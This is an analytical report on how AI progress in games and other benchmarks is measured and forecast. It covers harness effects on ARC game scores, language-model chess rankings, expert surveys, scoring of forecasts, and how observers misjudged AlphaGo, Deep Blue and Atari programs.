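With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that efficiency would still distinguish people from AI even after models could complete the games. It now reports that frontier models, once they understand how a game works, generally play about as efficiently as people.

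By Chollet's standard, that is a much more impressive result than a high score after decades of simulated practice. The result doesn't account for everything Astra learned before the test, or for expense. The best adapter run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for completing it. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards general ability but doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, since the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

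Other kinds of game can give a different impression. Luo and colleagues report results from GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 games. On average, the best model got 41.9% of the way to a task's goal, but it completed only 21.2% of the tasks, even though the game paused while it chose its actions. A novice human completed 55.3% and an expert 77.1%, but each figure comes from one person. The models were also older than Astra, so the results mostly show how much partial credit can overstate a player's success.

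### How much a harness can add

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released in July 2026, show how widely scores can vary on the 25 public games:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent software | 85.1% |

The NVIDIA result comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Its agents stored memories and wrote code to simulate the game, keeping this code for 22 of the 25 games. The computing budgets differed, so the sixfold gain over the official harness is only a rough indication. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat 13.3% as the limit of what people could do with the model.

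Luo and colleagues describe Kepler, a harness with which Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games. Kepler builds a simulation of each game and checks it against what has happened so far. But the score comes from final replays, after Kepler's author had developed it on the same games. An earlier perfect run was invalid because the game's source code had leaked to the model. Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the Standard harness on the semi-private games, which is much better evidence of how it handles games that nobody has prepared it for.

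Scores on the public and semi-private games aren't interchangeable even with the same harness. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so models should do better on the semi-private ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the semi-private set (7.8%). Public material about the games may have helped it on the public set, but the difference could also be chance, since that set is small.

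### The record up to November 2026

After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra used the adapter for that score while Sol used the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

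ARC Prize's *Results* page invites the same mistake, because it gives one score per model family without naming the harness. The table sets these headline scores beside the best Standard scores that Luo and colleagues list:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
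| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 65.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The headline scores jump in September and then saturate. The Standard scores rise sharply in both July and September, then improve further in November, with room left to rise. Relying on the headline scores would exaggerate the progress made in September, because part of that jump came from the change of harness.

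The harness also affects which model is ahead. At the high reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79.3% and GPT-6 Astra 54.8% with the Standard harness, but with the adapter Astra leads, 99.95% to 97.7%. Fable's best Standard score, 81.2%, comes from an earlier version of the model with different tuning, so 79.3% is the safer figure for the released version.

### Language models at chess

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a chess exhibition between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won, but it faced only three opponents because the exhibition was a knockout tournament. The organisers based their ranking on a larger set of games in which every model played every other.

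Google had promised more than a hundred matches for each pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but a later statement from the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, gives the number as "40+". If two models split 40 decisive games evenly, the margin of error on their rating difference is about 110 points either way, compared with about 70 for 100 games. A rating that combines results against several opponents is more precise, but small gaps in the ranking still mean little.

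The models received the position as text and had no chess software to help them or check their moves. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well they keep track of the pieces and make legal moves. Suppose a model made an illegal move 1% of the time and forfeited the game each time. It would lose a third of its 40-move games this way, however good its other moves were.

A later update, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models, and that their written reasoning refers to pawn structure and king safety. Such reasoning may help them choose good moves, but a model can write a sensible explanation for a bad move, so the game results are stronger evidence of how well they play.

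The ranking and the explanations don't show how well the models play by human standards, because the models are rated against other language models. *ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, allows a comparison with human play because it includes Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. None of the 13 language models tested, in more than 800 games, could beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random. Later models may well do better, and games against Maia or rated people would show by how much. Letting a model use a chess program such as Stockfish would raise its score enormously, but the score would then mainly measure whether the model can run the program.

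## Collecting expert judgements of progress and scoring them

Benchmark scores show how fast programs have improved, but not how much further they have to go. Some researchers have therefore asked experts what share of the distance to human ability a field has covered, and others have asked when a program will reach a particular milestone. The milestone forecasts are much easier to check, because anyone can compare them with what has happened by the predicted date.

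### The share of the distance covered

In August 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, spoke at a conference on probability in AI and wondered how far the field had come in twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the same question to about 15 experts he met at talks and conferences. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings replied that in his field, solving constraint problems, programs had already surpassed human ability twenty years earlier.

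If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years and keeps up the same pace, then

years left = T/f − T

With T at 20, an answer of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, and 10% gives 180. Small disagreements between low answers change the estimate a lot. An answer of 4% gives 480 years and 6% gives about 313, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 4% from 6%.

AI Impacts extrapolated the answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) and got a median of 372 years from 2020. That is what a 5% answer from 2012 implies, since eight of the 380 years had passed. AI Impacts had also asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 how much of the distance their area had covered since they started working in it. The same calculation gave very different results:

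| Who answered | Answers | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson pointed out that he had only asked people with 20 years' experience. Applying the same condition to the 2016 survey closes part of the gap, although only eight people meet it. The newcomers and the veterans may have given similar percentages. At the same rate of progress, someone who thought in 2016 that a field had covered 15% of the distance in five years would expect it to need another 28 years, or 24 from 2020, while an answer of 12% in 20 years would imply 143 years from 2020. These invented answers nearly reproduce the medians for the two groups. If the real answers were like them, some respondents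 may have picked a percentage that sounded suitably modest without thinking much about the number of years.

Acceleration is another possible explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up. Four of the nine people who answered this question for Hanson agreed, though the summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* puts the number at one, in conflict with its own table. If progress has sped up, newcomers have seen only the fast part, and a veteran's average pace is too low to extrapolate. Suppose that the pace doubles every ten years and a field has covered 5% of the distance in the last 20. The number of years n needed for the other 95% then satisfies

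2^(n/10) = 1 + 19 × 0.75 = 15.25

which gives 39 years instead of 380. So the assumption about acceleration matters more than anything the experts said about distance. Hanson saw no acceleration in August 2012, but AlexNet won the ImageNet competition within weeks. Two of his later respondents, Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault, told him in 2016 that progress had accelerated in the previous five years.

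The two surveys also covered different fields. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because people can easily redefine a field in hindsight around whatever has worked. The 2016 respondents described their own fields, and many wrote "deep learning" or "machine learning". The median was 32 years for these broad answers and 44 for the narrower ones, which is odd, since human-level machine learning as a whole should take at least as long as any one part of it. The comparison may contain a mistake, because AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones but used only 107 in total.

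A more basic objection is that "share of the way" has no defined scale. Suppose a chess program starts at 800 Elo points, a beginner's level, and gains 50 points a year towards Kasparov's 2851. After 20 years it has covered 49% of the Elo distance, and the formula correctly gives 21 more years. On Felten's ExpElo scale, which predicts the same game results, it has covered 0.24% of the distance, and the formula gives about 8,500 more years. An expert asked for a percentage has to choose a scale, probably without noticing.

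Extrapolating over centuries also assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. Computing power for AI research grew very roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's post. Another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10^56, which is physically impossible. Anyone who thinks human-level AI needs much less computing power than that should expect the remaining progress to take less than 372 years, or should doubt the 5% estimate.

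Cardie's 20% was one of the more optimistic answers, and it still implied that language processing would not reach human level until 2093. Nine years after she gave it, ChatGPT was writing passable school essays. ChatGPT did not match people at everything they do with language, but its abilities are hard to reconcile with steady progress of 1% a year. One could repair the question by asking what share of a fixed list of tasks programs can do, but that would make it a benchmark.

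### Forecasts for chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) the inventor Ray Kurzweil observed that chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human's rating stayed much the same, and predicted that programs would catch up in 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a year earlier than Kurzweil predicted.

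The accuracy of Kurzweil's prediction depends on how we score it. He was a year out if the test is beating the champion, and eight years out if it is the rating of a program that people could buy. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, was a supercomputer built only to play chess. But Kurzweil had extended a line of ratings, and on the Swedish rating list, where programs ran on ordinary machines, the best program didn't pass Kasparov until 2006.

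The best-known forecast for Go came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* in 2014 that programs might need about ten more years to beat the best players. After AlphaGo won, people often cited his forecast to show that experts had been surprised. Brundage objected that nobody had made a rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, and called the evidence "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, the same question in early 2015, and Bowling had answered five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years.

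| Forecast | Method | Due | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer is chess champion | Judgement | by 1967 | 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computer beats chess champion | Trend line | 1998 | 1997 |
| Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go | Trend line | 2015 | 2016 |
| Coulom, 2014: program beats top Go players | Judgement | about 2024 | 2016 |
| Bowling, 2015: superhuman Go | Judgement | by 2020 | 2016 |

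Both trend lines were right to within a year, while two of the three judgements were wrong by eight years or more, in opposite directions. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting also found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and Brundage cites similar results for technology forecasting.

But there are only five forecasts, and three of them were accurate. If the method made no difference, both trend-line forecasts would be among the accurate three 30% of the time. The selection is also biased, because people remember a trend line that came true and forget the others. Felten used a trend and an estimated ceiling to forecast that chess ratings would soon flatten, and his forecast was about five years too early.

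Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Brundage notes that progress in Go slowed after 2011, so a forecast made the same way in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. AlphaGo was then much stronger than the programs that made up the trend, which roughly cancelled out the slowdown.

Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated from the relation between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating to estimate its rating with the match's longer thinking time. The estimate was about Lee's level, and he concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. It won 4–1, but the result didn't really test his extrapolation, because DeepMind had also improved the program in the intervening months.

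### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score fairly than a single date. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Brundage published forecasts for the end of 2017 and scored them himself. He gave a 60% chance that the best median score on Atari would be between 400% and 500% of the human reference, and a 60% chance that the best mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. Both forecasts came true, as did his 60% forecast of superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes. His 70% forecast of a superhuman program for Montezuma's Revenge did not come true.

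These four forecasts about games have a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance. If the Montezuma's Revenge question had resolved the other way, his score would have been a respectable 0.14, so whether he looks like a good forecaster depends on a single question.

### Game milestones in the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey is a much better sample of expert opinion than the remarks about Go. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The questions included when 32 milestones would become feasible, and at least 24 people considered each milestone.

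Alexander checked the milestones in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows the seven about playing games, with two versions of the experts' median in years from 2016.

| Milestone | Median in the paper | Median in Alexander's table | Outcome by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best humans on new levels | 3 | 4 | Not reached |
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | Pluribus, 2019 |
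| StarCraft II, beating the best humans half the time | 6 | 4 | AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
| Beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 6.6 | 5 | Not reached |
| All Atari games, better than professional testers | 8.8 | 10 | Disputed |
| Any computer game, at novice level within 10 minutes | 12.4 | 10 | Not reached |
| Go, with no more practice than a human champion | 17.6 | 8.5 | Not reached |

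The medians differ because they come from different ways of combining the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Alexander used the median of the years people named. For Go, the choice of method moves the experts' forecast by nine years, from about 2025 to 2034, so anyone scoring the forecast needs to say which median they are using.

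AI met the poker milestone on time and is late on Angry Birds. The other milestones are harder to score. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the full wording of the StarCraft milestone, which requires a program to play from a video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information from the game's software, and its ranking didn't show that it could beat the best players. Alexander counts the StarCraft milestone as missed.

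He also counts Atari as not reached, but his table shortens the milestone to beating "the best human Atari players". The experts were asked about professional game testers, and by 2020 Agent57 had beaten the tester's scores in all 57 standard games. Whether the experts' forecasts look accurate therefore also depends on whether AI is compared with a tester or a record holder. Some doubt remains under the original wording, because the console has many more than 57 games. *Atari early*, a post on the survey's forecasts, concludes that the task was more likely than not already feasible, because a well-funded laboratory could probably have covered the remaining games within a year. The median expert had given only a 10% chance of that happening by 2021.

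The word "feasible" also makes the Angry Birds forecast hard to score. The game has a yearly competition for programs, but no laboratory has put anything like AlphaGo's resources into it. *Atari early* mentions that the competition's website cited the survey as a reason to try harder. If DeepMind could have built a champion by 2020 but didn't try, the experts were right about feasibility, even though every scorer marks them wrong.

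Across the 32 milestones, Alexander found that the experts' forecasts were too slow on six and too fast on six. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. A blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21, the same as a forecaster who said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time. The score was 0.19 until the author changed the verdicts on two doubtful milestones, one of them StarCraft. That change cut the experts' advantage over always guessing 50%, which scores 0.25, by a third.

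### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people, and the results cast doubt on the earlier success. Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the new panel's median date for the poker milestone was 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away. The experts again expected the Angry Birds milestone to be met first, and their expected order for the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2.

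Alexander suspects that people give a distance that sounds about right, whatever the year. If so, a forecast made six years later should move by six years. Across all the milestones the median date moved by three. For the seven games in the table it moved by six:

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
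| StarCraft II | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| Half of Atari games in 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 6 |
| Any game in 10 minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
| Go with human practice | 2024–25 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 8 |

Some of this movement was unavoidable, since nobody in 2022 could still predict that programs would master Angry Birds in 2020. When a milestone doesn't arrive on time, forecasters should also consider that it may be harder than it looked. Poker is the clearest failure because the milestone had already been reached, and forecasters who followed the field should have known. Perhaps many respondents worked in other areas, such as medical imaging, and understandably didn't follow poker, but then it is unclear why their opinion on it should count as expert.

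### Forecasts about images

Alexander's list also includes three milestones about images and video. The experts expected that by 2020 or 2021 programs would sort photographs into classes they hadn't been trained on, and he dates that achievement to 2021. They expected that by 2026 programs would turn a short video of a scene into a realistic view from another angle, which he also dates to 2021. They expected programs to recognise an object in real scenes after seeing a single labelled picture by 2024, but that milestone was still unresolved when he wrote.

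In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One consisted of CIFAR-10 pictures that had been altered slightly in order to mislead a classifier. The others tested video recognition, school and university exam questions, and competition mathematics. The forecasters, who came from the platform Hypermind, had these results in the first year:

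| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Progress was slower than forecast on altered pictures and much faster on the two text benchmarks. Both text results fell outside the forecasters' 90% range. The forecasters had not expected scores on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was ambitious.

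However, the MATH result came out on the day the forecast closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Scoring a forecast on a fixed date can mislead when a benchmark's scores move in jumps. The forecasters also couldn't extrapolate a trend from a single score of 7%.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the next round, which covered only the two text benchmarks. By then he had registered his own forecasts. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. He ranked the forecasting platform Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, that tournament's "superforecasters" (generalists with a good record on other subjects), and finally Hypermind.

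A year earlier he had believed that experts were worse than professional forecasters. He attributes the change partly to how much effort the experts made. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the experts in the tournament wrote down probabilities and could win a little money. This seems plausible and would also apply to many of the remarks about Go. He warns that his own record consists of two results. The tournament's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so he had to judge those forecasters against Metaculus's later estimates instead of actual scores.

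The best-known forecast about image analysis came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and hospitals were still training radiologists when the ten years ended in late 2026. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

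Radiologists' employment doesn't show whether Hinton was right about image reading, because radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors. A forecast about accuracy on a fixed set of scans would have been easy to score. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on a forecast of what hospitals would do with accurate software, and that forecast was clearly wrong.

### Larger samples

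Forecasting platforms have scored predictions on many more questions about AI, though few concern games or image classification. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI and says that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 such questions in which Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin than it did across all subjects. The AI questions may have been harder, so the smaller margin doesn't prove that AI is unusually difficult to predict.

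The forecasts also don't err consistently in one direction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, hosts a review of a Metaculus tournament in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The review mentions an earlier study of 64 AI questions that found weak evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. Steinhardt's first contest suggested the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too late.

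There is no record of forecasting accuracy on the questions people care about most. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whether forecasters are well calibrated. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and people checked it. Accurate forecasts about poker or Atari are weak evidence that forecasts reaching decades ahead will be accurate.

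### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one as they read the question, even if people think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks.

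The gap between tasks and occupations remained in the 2023 survey. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median was 2047 for tasks, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and 2116 for occupations, 48 years earlier. A 48-year change in one year is hard to explain by new evidence alone.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year ("In what year will the chance reach 50%?") or a probability ("What is the chance in 20 years' time?"), although someone with a clear forecast would give consistent answers to both. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found in a 2019 survey that people who named years for fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than people who named probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction, and averaged the results from the two forms because nobody knows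 which is more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change is too uncertain to count as a real shift. The 2019 respondents did, however, expect several milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the date for an AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034.

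Forecasts also differed greatly depending on where the experts had studied. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave an even chance of human-level AI within 30 years; for those with first degrees from North America, the figure was 74 years. Citations and seniority made little difference. The overall forecast of 45 years therefore depends partly on who replied.

Readers can also misread a conditional forecast. Suppose a panel sees an 80% chance that a milestone will arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, gives a median year of 2060. The panel then sees a 40% chance, half of 80%, that the milestone will arrive by 2060. The chance reaches 50% some years later, but readers could easily quote 2060 as that year.

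### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. In 2025 it gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, criticises the scenarios and the reported probabilities. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load some dishwashers. No scenario described progress roughly stopping, so someone who expected very little progress would have had to choose "slow". Seeing three ambitious descriptions might also have raised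 other respondents' expectations.

One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That is a reasonable defence of the answers, but the wording could still have affected them. To measure that effect, the Institute would have to give a different set of scenarios to a random half of the panel. The author said the Institute was testing the effects of wording in other parts of the survey.

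The objection to the percentages is stronger. The Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported that share as the scenario's probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will win a majority, and the second sees a 23% chance. If the second expert reports the most likely share instead of the average, they will answer zero. The Institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

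The post also cites an earlier survey by the Institute about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 750,000 times lower, at 1 in 15 million, when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The report's author thinks this problem is specific to very small probabilities, and he is probably right that it is weak evidence about questions with answers near 25%.

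## Judging what a system can do from watching it

Judgements of what a system can do now are quicker to check than forecasts, but people often publish them unchecked, sometimes without access to the system. The professional Go players who assessed AlphaGo in early 2016 had only its published games to judge from.

### Old games as evidence of AlphaGo's strength

Lee Sedol expected to win his March 2016 match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he thought the program's games against Fan Hui the previous October showed that it was a few levels below him. Daily Herald's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) reports the same remark as "slightly lower", so it is unclear how large a gap he saw. He also thought that AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve.

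Other professionals studied the October games and agreed with him, giving AlphaGo a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. A program with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least three games out of five in about one match in 117, and a program with a 5% chance would do so in about one in 860.

The professionals may have been roughly right about the October version. A 5–10% chance corresponds to a gap of about 380 to 510 Elo points, which a human professional would be very unlikely to close in five months. Schaeffer also reasoned from experience with people and older programs. He told Nature, in an interview reprinted by Scientific American, that AlphaGo was like a child prodigy who lacked experience, and recalled that chess machines took eight years to go from beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov.

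There were reasons to expect faster improvement. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, written before the match, found mistakes in the October games and considered which ones DeepMind could fix by March. Some had no quick fix, but DeepMind could add a library of openings, train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, and improve the quick playouts. Fan, who had promised DeepMind secrecy, hinted in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016) that Lee would face a much stronger machine than Fan had.

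Even DeepMind's team didn't know how strong the new version of AlphaGo was against a player of Lee's level. With so little information, the professionals' main mistake was overconfidence. Suppose one of them had accepted that the October version had a 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, but had seen an even chance that AlphaGo had since gained 400 Elo points. That professional would have given AlphaGo about a 28% chance of winning the match, instead of less than 1%.

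### Winning margins and apparent mistakes

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point in the first of their three games. Between two people, a half-point win usually suggests an even contest. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin.

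Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and a 10% chance of losing by 5, while another gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point and a 1% chance of losing by half a point. The first has an expected margin of 17.5 points and the second about half a point. AlphaGo would play the second because it is more likely to win. Its margin of victory is therefore very weak evidence of how much stronger it is than its opponent. AlphaGo's earlier wins against Ke in a series of online games were much better evidence.

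Commentators on the Lee match made a similar mistake when AlphaGo gave up points in an endgame. Irpan argued that the move consolidated a win. People like a large lead because they know their predictions are rough, but a program with an accurate estimate can do without one. Irpan may be giving the move too much credit. If two moves have practically the same chance of winning, a program built this way has no reason to prefer the one that gains more points, so giving up some of those points may not make the win any safer.

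AlphaGo's play could also look much worse than its overall strength when it was behind. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes its loss to Lee in the fourth game, where it made threats that Lee could easily refute and that only damaged its own position. Someone who saw only those moves would have taken it for a weak amateur. The fault was real, but it appeared only when AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had dropped, so it was a poor guide to the other games.

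Once a program plays better than the experts judging it, they can no longer easily tell a mistake from a good move they don't understand. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that an early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but might have been an effective new idea, and that commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. DeepMind later wrote that some of AlphaGo's openings went against conventional advice but proved sound on closer study. DeepMind had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can test it by playing out the positions.

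A strange move by a strong program can also be a plain blunder rather than a deep idea, as when KataGo lost rings of stones.

### Kasparov and the random move

Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, but Deep Blue's 44th move puzzled him. According to The Verge's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win*, Murray Campbell, who helped design the machine, explained years later that a bug had stopped it from selecting a move, so it played one at random. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell, believes Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence.

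Many retellings present this as the reason Kasparov lost the match. TIME links the bug to a move so unlike a machine's that Kasparov was sure IBM had cheated. Finley, in Wired, links it to a move that grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praised as a refined way of "defending while ahead". But Deep Blue was about to lose the first game when it played the random move, so Seirawan must have meant a different one. The accounts seem to combine a random move in the first game with a good one in a later game.

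Silver's explanation is therefore plausible but hard to confirm. Boyd, of the University of Houston, thinks nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. Campbell's account does support the conclusion that a world champion could not work out from one move how the machine had chosen it. An observer who sees only the move can't tell whether it came from a plan too deep to follow or from no plan at all. IBM's engineers could look at the program and its records, which Kasparov could not see.

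Knowing how Deep Blue worked was not enough to judge its strength either. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell says it searched 100 to 200 million positions a second and usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side. His team was confident that the machine had improved greatly since losing to Kasparov in 1996, but he still expected the rematch to end in a draw, even on the day of the final game, which Deep Blue won.

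### Jerky play in Breakout

Constantin watched a video of an Atari program playing Breakout and noticed that the paddle moved erratically and jerkily. The program didn't move the paddle to where the ball was going to land, as a person who understood how balls bounce would. It still found the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the bricks and letting the ball bounce around behind them. She saw the same in Pong, where a program that had learned the game moved more jerkily than a hand-written one but played much better.

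Breakout awards points only for bricks and doesn't penalize movement, so a paddle that trembles but reaches the ball in time scores as much as one that moves smoothly. Such trembling can therefore be optimal, although Constantin thought it obviously couldn't be. Training doesn't reward the program for removing it, just as AlphaGo's training didn't reward winning by a larger margin.

Her other conclusion, that the program had learned what to do without learning a general principle of how balls bounce, holds up better. Experiments in which raising the paddle slightly ruined a Breakout program's play support her, though they used a different program. Her impressions predicted the score poorly but were a reasonable guide to how the program would cope with a changed game. She would have needed the paddle experiment to know which impression to trust.

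### Inferring one ability from another

If a person can solve a hard physics problem, we can safely assume they can add. People make the same kind of inference about AI systems. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these inferences and how often the inferences mislead them.

Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

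In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise their estimates. People learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from seeing it correctly answer a question about a television comedy. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to prompt a revision. Given one pair that had prompted a revision and one that hadn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that considered only whether the model's first answer was right. People evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure than to success. BERT's average estimate of the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

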